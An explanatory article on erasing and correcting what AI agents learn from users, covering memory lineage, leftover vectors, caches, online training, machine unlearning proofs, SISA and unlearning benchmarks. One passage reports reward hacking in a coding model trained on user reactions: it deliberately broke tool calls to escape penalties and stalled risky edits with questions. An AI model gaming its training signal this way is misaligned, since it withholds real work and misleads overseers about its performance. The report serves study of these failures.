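# Removing and correcting what AI agents have learned from their users

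## Where a working agent keeps what it learned from users

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model and tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account to carry out tasks in many steps. The model does not remember users, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed during use, and it bases each reply only on the text that the surrounding software supplies. To use in March what a user said in January, an agent therefore needs a memory outside the model. Developers have built many kinds, including logs, summaries, profiles, search indexes and libraries of learned procedures. Some developers also train the model on conversations, which does change its weights.

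Removing something from an agent's memory is harder than adding it. The model writes much of this memory itself, based on what the user said, and the user may never have seen what it wrote.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) illustrates the problem with a user named Alice, who tells her agent her new door code, 74200. At the end of the day, the agent saves to its memory a summary of their conversation and, as a separate fact, the code itself. The following week, it uses the summary to add an entry to Alice's profile. Alice then asks the agent to forget her message. If the software deletes only the message, the code survives in the fact, the summary and the profile entry, and possibly in the database's unused pages, the search index and last night's backup.

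Alice's message is a *source record*, an input stored exactly as the agent received it. Tool results are source records too. The summary, the fact and the profile entry are *derived memories*, which the agent wrote from source records. *Lineage* is the record of which memories came from which earlier ones, and the *lineage closure* of a message is the message plus everything derived from it, directly or through other memories. The closure of Alice's message contains four objects, not counting indexes and backups. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives much the same definition for ordinary chat histories, where deleting a message means also deleting every reply the model wrote with that message in its context, then every reply it wrote with any of those replies in its context, and so on.

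That rule is strict, since many of those replies will never mention the code. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets in conversations and had a small model of 1.5 billion parameters write the memory. Fourteen of the secrets appeared word for word in something the model had written, and the topic appeared for 22. But nobody can tell which secrets were copied without checking what the model wrote, and a search for the digits will miss a paraphrase.

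### The places

The 2025 survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* sorts agent memory into text that people can open and edit, model parameters, and the numerical states inside a running model. Alice's code starts as text but can end up in all three.

The *current context* is the text the model is currently given. If Alice makes her request in the same session, her earlier message is still there. Waiting for it to drop out of range does not help much. Ohrimenko gave a model only the five most recent messages at each turn, in a conversation that began with the user saying where they lived. By the eighth message that statement was out of range, but the reply still contained the location because an earlier reply had repeated it and was still in range.

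OpenClaw, an agent framework that people run on their own devices, is a real example of how an agent stores *raw logs* and the *summaries, facts and profiles* drawn from them. Its layout is close to Alice's. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the agent keeps dated daily notes, a file for lasting facts and a file for the user's profile. Just before the software compresses a long conversation, it runs a silent turn that prompts the model to save anything important to the daily note. A scheduled background job called "dreaming" later moves selected material into the file of lasting facts and merges it with older entries. OpenAI also uses "dreaming" for the process that synthesizes ChatGPT's memories, which users can review as a summary.

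Memories become hard to trace to their sources once they are merged. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026) reports that after one round of dreaming, nothing reliably connected a piece of memory text to the sessions behind it, so the developers decided to record lineage when the text is written. The command for forgetting a session also leaves the transcripts in place, as OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* warns, and deleting the session itself ordinarily keeps an archived copy.

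To search memories by meaning, the software converts each text into an *embedding*, a vector (a long list of numbers) that is close to the vectors of similar texts. Vector databases link these vectors into a graph. Removing a vector from the graph is awkward, so the databases tend to mark the record as deleted and leave the vector on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from the database ChromaDB with its normal command. Queries for those records then returned nothing, but all 500 vectors were still in the index file, practically unchanged. The index type they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no working delete command. Their evidence on Weaviate, another database, is weaker because they could not read its storage format and saw only that disk use grew after the deletion.

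*Caches* hold results that the software has already computed and may need again. The important one for a running agent is the KV cache, which stores the model's internal numerical state for text it has read. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation for each word. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that a forget request has to reach this cache too, because the model computed it with the unwanted text in its context. A cache can also hold information that the visible text doesn't. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could reach different decisions from a reused cache than from a fresh one built on the same visible text.

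Agents also store *procedures*, or skills, which the model compiles from several earlier runs of a task, and *plans* they have yet to carry out. If Alice's assistant has arranged to let a courier in on Friday, the plan may contain the code, or only a step that makes sense because the agent knew the code.

Unlike these methods, online training changes the model's weights. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal agent's model on its user's replies as they come in. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", a separate judging model votes several times on whether the agent's last action was good, bad or neutral, and the majority vote becomes a reward. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a usable correction and, if it does, condenses it into a short hint. The system appends the hint to the original prompt, records which words become more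 likely in the same model's output, and trains the model to make those words more likely without the hint. The remark's effect is then a small change spread across the weights, so deleting the remark from the log doesn't undo it, and the weights contain no entry to look up. Developers who keep such changes in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model, can detach it, but this also removes everything else the adapter learned.

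Restoring a backup quietly brings back deleted data. "A deletion that survives in a backup namespace is not a deletion," as OpenClaw's developers put it. Deleting a memory can also create a copy of it. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, and found that its delete operation writes the deleted memory's text into a history table.

An agent may also have sent information outside its own system. If the assistant texted the code to Alice's cleaner last week, deleting it from the assistant's own stores won't remove it from the cleaner's phone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that a follow-up step can correct an outside record but does not undo the disclosure. The survey also matches each place inside a system with its own kind of removal, and these kinds differ greatly.

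| Place | How it gets written | What removal means there |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | The software assembles it for each reply from messages, retrieved memories and tool results | Rebuild it without the message and without the replies or summaries that drew on it |
| Raw logs | The software saves each message as it arrives | Delete the record and its archived copies |
| Summaries, facts, profiles | The model writes them from logs and from older memories, often in the background | Delete every entry in the lineage closure, or write it again from what remains |
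| Embeddings and search indexes | A second model turns each text into numbers, and the database links them | Erase the numbers on disk and rebuild the index, or destroy the key that decrypts them |
| Caches | The software keeps computed results for reuse | Empty them, or cut them back to the point before the message arrived |
| Procedures and plans | The model distils them from earlier runs or from the current task | Withdraw them, along with later procedures that learned from them, and plan again |
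| Adapters and weights | Developers train on logged interactions | Retrain without the data, detach the adapter, or change the weights to approximate retraining |
| Backups | A scheduled job copies everything, and some databases also log old values | Destroy each copy or its key, and stop a restore from bringing the record back |
| Sent files and messages | The agent's own tool calls | Ask the recipient to delete them; the disclosure stands |

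### What the user is asking for

"Forget that" can be a request for quite different work.

Alice may want the code gone because it is private. Ohrimenko lists privacy among the reasons people delete data, along with the data being out of date, not wanting it used for personalization, and fearing that an agent with tools will leak it. This is *erasure of a person's data*, which the right to erasure in European law can support. The request covers the information itself, which may appear in more places than the message Alice points at. If she repeated the code in another conversation, the agent will still have it after forgetting that one message.

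Suppose Alice had told the agent to give her cleaner the code whenever the cleaner asked, and now takes that back. Getting the agent to stop following the instruction matters much more here than erasing its text, and to stop, the agent has to remember that Alice *withdrew* it. If the instruction is just deleted from memory, the agent may find the old daily note, or notice that it sent the code on ten earlier Tuesdays, and keep sending it. Background consolidation makes this worse because it rereads old notes and can write the instruction into memory again. OpenClaw has a tool for explicitly cancelling standing instructions of the form "when this happens, do that". For a changed preference, its guidance is to replace the old one in the profile and keep any useful history in the dated notes.

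Even plain erasure requires a record. When a user forgets a session, OpenClaw permanently records that the session is forgotten, so that later passes over the archives do not bring its contents back. This record, called a tombstone, holds an identifier, a reason and a time, but none of the content. That is enough for erasing the door code, but an instruction like "do not give the cleaner the code" has to mention both the cleaner and the code to be useful. So a user who wants an instruction withdrawn and every trace of it erased is making conflicting requests, and someone has to choose between them.

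A *bad lesson* is different again, because it may contain no information about any person. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on how users respond to it and releases a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two bad habits the model learned this way. The training system discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking users questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor's engineers fixed both habits by changing what they rewarded. Searching the system for names, addresses or a particular user's words would have found nothing to remove. Neither habit came from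 a single false statement that a user could retract, as each update draws on billions of tokens of interaction.

An agent can also store lessons as text. If it writes procedures from its own past runs and one of those procedures is faulty, it will use that procedure, log the outcome, and learn the next procedure from that log. By the time anyone notices the fault, later procedures will have been based on it.

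### Deletion, correction, suppression, unlearning

*Deletion* removes a stored item, such as a message, a summary, or a row in an index. The item's influence may remain elsewhere, so Xu and colleagues distinguish deleting an item from removing its influence.

*Correction* replaces one value with another, and in some systems it works where deletion does not. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark of plain-language forget requests, includes a memory system called A-MEM that can overwrite a stored note but never delete one. Requests to replace a fact almost always succeed in A-MEM, while requests to delete one mostly fail. In such a system, Alice would have a better chance of removing her old code by giving the agent a fake new one than by asking it to forget the old one. The simplest design in the benchmark appends every turn to a raw store and cannot remove anything.

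*Suppression* stops a system from saying or using something that it still holds. A common example is telling a model to forget something. When Yao and colleagues tried this, the result looked much better on a single task-like question, but a set of six probing questions drew out the target every time. Researchers disagree about where deletion ends and suppression begins. Ohrimenko considers a message deleted once the model can never receive it again, even if the bytes stay on disk. Chakraborttii and colleagues, who worry about a thief with a copy of the disk, consider the same state a failed deletion. Both positions are reasonable given the threats they address. In the stricter usage, hiding a record that the system still stores is suppression.

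*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used to train it. The *forget set* F is the part of the training data D whose influence must be removed, and the *retain set* R is the rest of D, whose influence must stay. Retraining from scratch on R with the training procedure A, which involves some randomness, gives the reference model A(R). Unlearning is *exact* when the model it produces has the same probability distribution as A(R); matching answers on a list of test questions is not enough. *Approximate unlearning* uses less computation to change the weights so that the model behaves like A(R), but usually without a proof that it succeeds.

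The forget set and the retain set are also useful ideas outside the weights, though a single sentence can contain material from both. Suppose one memory entry combines Alice's door code with a dentist's appointment from another session. If the user asks OpenClaw to forget either session, it removes the whole entry rather than asking a model to edit out one part. Forgetting the door code session therefore also removes the appointment, unless a later pass writes it again from the remaining session. When an agent has learned a bad lesson, it may be impossible to specify the forget set, because nobody knows which interactions taught the lesson.

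### What stays behind

*Residue* is whatever remains of deleted information in any part of the system. Xu and colleagues classify it by the effects it can still have. This classification matters because a test for one kind of residue can miss the others completely.

Some residue is *readable*, such as the sentence "Alice's door code is 74200" in an old summary or an unused database page. Searching the right file for the digits will find it.

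Other residue only affects the agent's behaviour. Yao and colleagues removed a revoked preference from the source text of a running agent. The agent never printed the original wording again, so it would have passed a check that looked only for that wording. But it still acted on the preference in 80% of episodes, because the model's own summary had restated it in other terms. When a user withdraws an instruction, this is the residue that matters.

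Some residue *permits reconstruction* of deleted information that can't be read in it directly. In Ohrimenko's example, a user deletes both messages that mention living in Paris, but later messages in the conversation still reveal the city. Text can also be reconstructed from its embedding, a vector of numbers. Chakraborttii and colleagues ran deleted vectors through a model that guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the target, and revises the guess. From 98 short biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which are full of physicians' shorthand, so the danger depends heavily on how well the guessing model suits the text. As guessing models improve, they could recover more from the vectors that remain on disk.

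Their remedy is to encrypt each vector and destroy the key on deletion, which reduced recovery to zero in their tests. This works only if the key can't be recovered. An ordinary delete in SQLite, a common small database, leaves the key readable in the file's free pages.

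## What can be guaranteed in theory

Searching for traces of deleted information can reveal that a deletion failed, but it can't prove that one worked. A proof can, because it covers every trace, including those nobody thought to look for. However, it depends on assumptions that are often strong for learning agents. Most of the proofs concern model weights and come from research, begun in 2015, on ordinary trained models. Two results from 2026 concern running agents and the memory they write.

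### Matching a retrained model

An unlearning procedure counts as exact only if it matches the distribution of the retrained model A(R) for every dataset and every forget set.

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same data end in different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, add that two different datasets can also lead to the same weights. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of data points that all lie exactly on a straight line, where removing one point doesn't change the fitted line. The weights alone therefore can't show whether a model has unlearned something. The guarantee applies to the procedure, and it doesn't ensure that an outsider can check whether a company followed it.

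Matching the retrained model is also different from making the model as ignorant as possible. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, explain why too much ignorance can reveal that something was forgotten. Suppose Alice's agent learns to manage her medication and, separately, her calendar, and is then made to forget the medication task. An agent that had never handled the medication could still make some sensible guesses about it from its calendar work. If Alice's agent answers at random instead, a visitor can tell that it used to know something.

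### Certified removal

Exact equality is hard to reach cheaply, so many proofs establish closeness instead. *Certified removal* requires that, for every set O of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in O) + δ,

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The number ε limits how far the probability of any outcome can shift, and δ is a small extra allowance. With both at zero, this is exact unlearning. With ε = 0.1, an outcome that retraining produces 10% of the time can occur about 11% of the time after unlearning, plus δ. With ε = 5, an outcome with a probability of 0.5% can rise to 74%, so the certificate is worth very little. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, worry that companies will advertise such guarantees without giving the numbers.

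The formula comes from *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training so that no single record changes the result much. This limits each person's influence without removing it. Removing everyone's influence would stop the model from learning at all, as Bourtoule and colleagues note, but unlearning only has to remove the influence of the people who ask.

Guarantees are easiest to prove for models that use the data only through sums. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes how Cao and Yang, who introduced machine unlearning in 2015, put a layer of summations between the data and the learning algorithm. If a model uses only the average of 100 users' values, which total 5,000, then removing Alice's value of 60 means subtracting it from the total and dividing the remaining 4,940 by 99. This works well if the algorithm fixes all its sums in advance. But each step of training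 a neural network depends on the results of earlier steps, and Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the method's error then grows without limit unless there are few steps.

Other early proofs cover narrow classes of models. Ginart and colleagues (2019) covered a version of k-means, a method for sorting data into clusters. Guo and colleagues (2020) covered linear models. They estimate how the best weights would change without the deleted record, adjust the weights by that amount in one step, and add random noise to hide the remaining error. Neel and colleagues (2021) run a few more training steps on the remaining data and then add noise.

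The last two methods rely on a *convex* loss. The loss measures a model's error, and a convex one is shaped like a bowl. Under mild extra conditions, the bowl has a single lowest point, and deleting one record moves that point only slightly, by a provably bounded amount. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and the deleted record may have determined which one training ended up in.

*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows that, for a model with a convex loss and noise added at every step, 4κ·ln(ε₁/ε₂) steps are enough to reduce a deleted record's influence from ε₁ to ε₂. Here κ measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. With κ = 10, going from 1 to 0.01 takes about 184 steps, however many records the request covers. The paper also gives a proof for non-convex losses, but it requires the loss to be smooth and to have an upper limit, which the usual loss for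 training language models lacks.

For deep networks, provable guarantees tend to depend on restricting how the model is trained rather than on repairing it afterwards. One approach, which Gupta and colleagues credit to Golatkar and colleagues, trains the deep part on data that nobody will ask to delete and uses people's data only for a final convex stage. Liu's 2024 overview lists further obstacles for large models, including memory use and guarantees that weaken as deletion requests accumulate. At best, ε grows with the square root of the number of requests, so 100 requests make it ten times as large. The survey by Xu and colleagues, which covers research up to August 2026, still describes approximate guarantees as holding only under specified assumptions.

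### SISA

The best-known exact method for deep networks is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), by Bourtoule and colleagues. It limits in advance how far any record's influence can spread.

1. Split the training data at random into equal parts, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
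4. To answer a question, let all the models vote.
5. To delete a record, find its shard, go back to the copy saved before its slice, and train again from there without the record.

With 20 shards, one request means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. Dividing each shard into 50 slices reduces the expected work to about 67% of that, or 3.4% of retraining everything, if the record is equally likely to be in any slice.

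The saving shrinks quickly as requests come in. Suppose the company collects 20 requests and the records are spread at random across 20 shards. The probability that a given shard is unaffected is 0.95 for one request and 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, for all 20. The company would therefore have to retrain about 64% of the shards, or around 13. With 60 requests the figure is 95%, which fits the published finding that sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard. Handling the 20 requests one at a time would mean 20 shard retrainings, as much work as one full retraining. Batching them saves about a third of that work, but the company keeps using the data while it waits.

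Splitting the data also lowers accuracy, because each model is trained on only a small part of it. On a dataset of shopping records, a system with 20 shards of 50 slices each handled 8 requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the same setup handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the system's top five predictions fell by 19.45 percentage points.

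Accuracy fell much less when every shard's model started from one already trained on public data. With ten shards, the loss on a smaller image dataset was about four points. This setup is closer to what an agent's developers do, which is to start with a general model and train it further on user data. The guarantee then covers the user data but not what the general model had already learned.

SISA may not be strictly exact. Liu notes that after many deletions some shards can hold far more data than others, whereas a fresh split would make them equal. Gupta and colleagues fix this with a variant in which each record joins each shard independently at random, so removing a record leaves the others placed as they would have been without it.

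### When users react to the model

These proofs mostly assume that people decide what to delete without looking at the model, but users of an agent decide based on how it behaves. For example, Alice asks her agent to forget something because it brought the subject up in front of a guest.

Gupta and colleagues use a deliberately crude example to show what can go wrong. A dataset contains two copies of every record, and SISA scatters them over three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right answer for records in its own shard and a blank for all others. The majority vote is right when the two copies are in different shards, as they are for about two thirds of the records. Then everyone whose record the system gets right asks for deletion. In every remaining pair, both copies are in the same shard, so two of the three models return a blank and the system gets everything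 wrong. Retraining from scratch would reshuffle the pairs and get about two thirds right again. The unlearned system is therefore very different from a retrained one, even though SISA carried out every request correctly.

They also attacked real image classifiers whose models were public. They guessed which shard each record belonged to by checking which model was most confident about it, and their deletions left a pattern that full retraining would not have produced.

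Their remedy is to add noise to the votes, so that the published answers reveal little about which record went where. Each answer uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, and when the budget runs out, the company has to retrain everything. They acknowledge that the constants in their theorem are too poor to be useful in most realistic settings, although modest noise did stop their own attack. Methods like Guo's avoid the original problem because they draw fresh noise after the request, so a user can't base the request on that noise.

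Chourasia and Shah argue that even perfect retraining can fail to protect a deleted record. Their example is a "model" that just publishes the sum of its data. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2}, with sum −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, with sum 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks to leave; otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The company then recomputes the sum from the remaining data, getting 2 for the first dataset and −2 for the second. An observer who sees only this final number, but knows how people react, can work out whether the deleted records included −1 or 1. In real life, a model might expose one member of a group, and others in the group might then withdraw. Their absence from the next version would reveal information about the first person.

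Their alternative is to compare the result with one that never depended on the deleted record, even through other people's requests. This also requires protecting the people who stay, since their later choices can carry information about that record. If requesters have seen p earlier versions of the model, the bound grows by p times the privacy bound for a single version. Cursor releases up to one version every five hours, which would be about 1,750 a year. Even a very strict bound of 0.01 per version would then add up to 17.5, which is too loose to guarantee much.

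### Reconstructing a history without the message

The comparison is even harder for an agent that keeps learning, because what it learns from one user can change its later sessions with others. If a coding assistant learns a habit from Alice, Bob's later sessions will contain his reactions to that habit. This violates ordinary unlearning's assumption that the retain set would have been the same without the forget set. Retraining with Bob's data but without Alice's therefore doesn't give the model that would have existed without Alice. To get that model, somebody would have to reconstruct how Bob's sessions would have gone if the assistant had never learned from her.

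Yao and colleagues define this history precisely for a running agent. At each step t, the agent combines its previous state with a new input, such as a message or a tool result, to produce its next state. The state includes its working memory, plans and cache. Suppose the unwanted information enters at step τ and the request to forget it comes after step T. The reference agent received the same inputs, except that its input at step τ did not contain the information. Forgetting is exact if the real agent ends up in the same state as the reference agent.

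The two agents are identical up to step τ − 1, so the agent doesn't need to replay those steps. Every state from step τ onwards may depend on the information, so the agent has to replay the remaining T − τ + 1 steps. If Alice mentions her door code at step 81 of 100, the agent replays 20 steps, and if she mentions it at step 5, it replays 96. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can replay fewer steps in the worst case if it can only read saved states or run the agent forward. The idea is much like SISA's slices, except that the order is chronological.

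In their tests, the replayed agent's output matched a fully restarted agent's word for word in all 450 trials, with the random choices held equal. Rebuilding the session from a transcript with the target's text removed produced a match in 1% of trials. The replayed agent's match follows from the proof, so it mainly confirms that they implemented the method correctly.

The proof assumes that the model's random choices can be repeated and that the outside world can be restored, so it doesn't cover an email the agent has already sent. It also assumes that every later input was recorded and can be replayed, which isn't possible if the developer deleted the raw logs early to protect privacy.

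A bigger difficulty is that people would have said different things without the removed information. Suppose Alice gives the code, the agent asks whether to pass it to the cleaner, and she answers "yes, at nine". Without the code, the agent wouldn't have asked, but the replay still feeds it her answer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover human turns that would have differed. Xu and colleagues recommend holding other inputs fixed where feasible and stating which events the replay can reproduce.

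*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) defines deletion in a way that leaves other people's messages unchanged. A company may use Alice's data freely until she deletes it. Afterwards, the state of its system must be one that could plausibly have arisen without her, given the messages that everyone else really sent. If Bob quoted one of her posts, his message keeps the quotation. This standard is workable because nobody has to guess what Bob would have written otherwise. But it allows an agent to keep what other people said about Alice, which may be what she wanted removed.

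### Learning on a trial basis

Liu, Liu and Stone avoid reconstructing history by storing lessons that may not be kept separately from the start. They imagine a service robot that learns to help someone through a medical treatment. After recovering, the person wants no sign of the treatment left when a friend visits. Under their scheme, the user labels each task as one to remember, learn temporarily or forget.

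The CLPU-DER++ method trains its main network directly on tasks the user wants remembered. For a temporary task, it copies the main network, trains the copy, and saves a small sample of the task's examples. If the user says "forget", it deletes the copy and the sample. The main network was never trained on the task, so the forgetting is exact. If the user says "remember", it trains the main network to imitate the copy on the saved sample while rehearsing samples from older tasks, and then deletes the copy.

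The guarantee holds only if the main network never rehearses examples from a temporary task. The paper's description of merging limits rehearsal to tasks the user has chosen to keep. But in its pseudocode, read literally, the network rehearses every task the agent currently holds, including temporary ones, which would break the guarantee.

Liu and colleagues tested it on sequences of five image-classification tasks, two of which the agent had to forget. They compared the agent's answers on the forgotten tasks with those of agents that had never learned them. Between 92% and 100% of the differences were no larger than the differences among the agents that had never learned the tasks. For the standard continual-learning methods they adapted, which keep everything in one network, the figure was 0% on three of the four benchmarks. Accuracy on the remaining tasks was slightly lower than with the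 best of those methods, for example 63.9% against 66.7% on the hardest benchmark.

The main drawback is that every temporary task needs a complete extra network, which takes 14 gigabytes for a language model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each. Small adapters attached to a fixed model would need much less memory and could give the same guarantee. Until the user decides, though, other tasks can't benefit from what the agent learned in the temporary one.

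The need for advance notice is harder to fix. Once a lesson is in the main network, later training builds on it and there is no separate copy to delete. The user therefore has to mark a lesson as temporary before the agent learns it, but people often realize only later that they want a lesson removed. A developer could treat every lesson as temporary by default, but the number of copies would keep growing, and once a copy was merged into the main network, its lesson could no longer be deleted.

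### What the writer never saw

Text memory allows a stronger guarantee, because the developer can record exactly what was in the model's context each time it wrote something. When the model writes a new memory, Ameur and colleagues record every message and older memory in its context as a parent of the new one, so nobody has to judge which of them the model actually used.

From this rule, Ameur and colleagues prove the *context confinement lemma*. They assume that the model's output is determined by its context, its weights and some random choices, and that the source records are statistically independent of one another. Under these assumptions, everything outside a message's lineage closure is independent of what the message contained. They prove this by taking the memories in the order the agent wrote them. A memory outside the closure has no parent inside it, so its context contained only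 material that didn't depend on the message, and the memory therefore doesn't depend on the message either. Deleting the closure thus removes every trace of the message from the written memory, including paraphrases that no search would find. They build an encryption scheme on this result.

Replay gives the agent the memories it would have had without the message. The lemma gives a weaker guarantee, that once the closure is deleted, none of the remaining memories depend on the message. Deletion also removes anything useful in those entries, such as the dentist's appointment. A rule that records only the most likely parents would delete less, but the proof would no longer hold, because the model may have copied a detail from a source the rule left out.

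The developer's software must also have access to the whole context. If a tool reads the memory files directly and passes the text to the model, the record of parents is incomplete. Search leaves a subtler gap, because the proof takes the lineage as given. If the agent retrieves the three memories that best match a question and Alice's message is not among them, its absence reveals a little about the message's content.

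Even with a complete record, the guarantee has three limits that Ameur and colleagues say no storage scheme can remove. The first is the information already in the model's weights. If developers trained the model on Alice's conversations, it could write her code into a new memory even when the message isn't in its context.

The second is what other sources repeat, such as another message in which Alice gave the code. The assumption of independence is also doubtful here, because people in a real conversation respond to what the agent says. A later "yes, give her that code" is a separate source record, but Alice would not have sent it without the first message. The lemma and the replay proof are both weak here, since neither can undo how the agent's words affected the people it talks to.

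The third is anything that someone copied out of the system before the request, such as the code on the cleaner's phone.

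## Experiments on removing data from model weights

SISA and other exact methods work only if developers set them up before training, and Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, consider them too expensive for large language models. If a model has already learned Alice's door code from her conversations, the practical option is to train it a little more to make it forget the code. Such approximate unlearning rarely comes with a proof that the information is gone, so researchers judge it by experiment. They mostly test plain language models rather than agents, and the models have to forget books, news articles or invented biographies rather than real conversations.

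### The loss functions

A language model gives every possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, p(y|x). Ordinary training makes the right answer more likely by lowering the loss −log p(y|x). Most unlearning methods keep the procedure and change the loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the general form:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

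L_forget is high when the model still remembers the forget set, L_retain is high when the model does badly on the retain set, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

*Gradient ascent* drops the retain term and runs training in reverse. It minimizes log p(y|x), averaged over the forget set, which makes the remembered answers less likely. This loss has no lower bound. A drop in probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers it as much as a drop from certainty to one in a thousand. Training therefore keeps reducing an answer's probability long after the answer has become unlikely, and this damages weights that other knowledge depends on.

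*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set to repair this damage:

L = log p(y|x) on the forget set − α × log p(y|x) on the retain set

*KL-regularised ascent* protects the retain set differently:

L = log p(y|x) on the forget set + α × KL(original model, new model) on the retain set

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Gradient difference trains the model to give the recorded answer, whereas the KL term trains it to keep all the original model's predictions on that text, including the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives.

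*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses the missing floor. In preference training, a model usually sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the one people preferred. Negative preference optimization (NPO) has no preferred answer and treats everything in the forget set as rejected. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, the loss is

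L = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

As r falls to zero, the loss falls to its minimum of zero. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, at a rate that β controls. When the answer is a thousand times less likely than it was at the start, the gradient is 0.4% of gradient ascent's with β = 0.9, the value used in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), and 67% with β = 0.1, another common choice. How gentle NPO is therefore depends heavily on β. Its gentleness is also a drawback, since *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does.

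*Representation-based methods* work on the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The best known is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. If h is the activation at a chosen layer, u a fixed random direction and c its strength, the loss is

L = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h_original(retain text)‖²

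*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that this method pushes the activations for every forget text towards the same random point, while retain texts keep their original activations. For forget texts, the later layers then have nothing useful to build an answer from. The method protects only the kinds of text that developers included in the retain set.

### What the benchmarks measure

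In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created a test in which the source of every fact is known. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained models on all 4,000 pairs. The models must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. These invented authors are fairly similar to private people whose details appear in only a few training records.

TOFU gives two scores. *Model utility* combines results on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts, so it measures damage both near the forget set and far from it. *Forget quality* is based on the truth ratio, which is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer. The rewording matters because a model may stop reproducing the exact sentence it memorized but still be able to give the fact in other words. A statistical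 test compares these ratios with those of a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried was effective.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests eight unlearning methods on real text from the Harry Potter novels and BBC news articles. It checks whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether membership inference (a statistical test of whether given data were used in training) reveals that the model once learned it. It also measures how well the model does on the retain set, and the effects of larger forget sets and of several requests in a row. Most of the methods reduced reciting and answering to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage under membership inference.

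A method can fail this leakage test by removing too much, as with the agent that answered at random about Alice's medication. A model assigns a moderately low probability to a news article it wasn't trained on, so an extremely low probability reveals that the article was removed.

The choice of scores can decide which method looks best. The survey by Xu and colleagues describes a comparison on the TOFU benchmark in which gradient difference strongly suppressed the target but did badly on privacy. Leaving privacy out of the total score reversed the ranking in favour of gradient difference. So a claim that one method beats another means little unless it lists what the methods had to preserve.

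### Removed or only hidden

Most of these scores are based on the model's answers, so a model trained to withhold information can score as well as one whose weights no longer contain it. Two studies in 2024 showed that the standard methods at the time mostly trained models to withhold information.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a relearning test, which briefly retrains a model to see whether unlearned knowledge comes back. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn 785 facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and asked about the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event barely helps in guessing the year of another, so if the model recovers the remaining fifth, those answers must have stayed in its weights.

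The experiments covered gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. After retraining, every model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Allowing a larger loss of retained accuracy didn't help much. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that retained accuracy fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the years it was meant to remove.

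The result was different for facts learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays and then removed them. RMU still failed, but with the two other methods the model regained less than 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so there may have been little left to recover. This case is more relevant to agents, because they learn from their users after pretraining. But the experiment used a single dataset of isolated facts, and Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. A habit that an agent picked up over months of online training might involve deeper changes.

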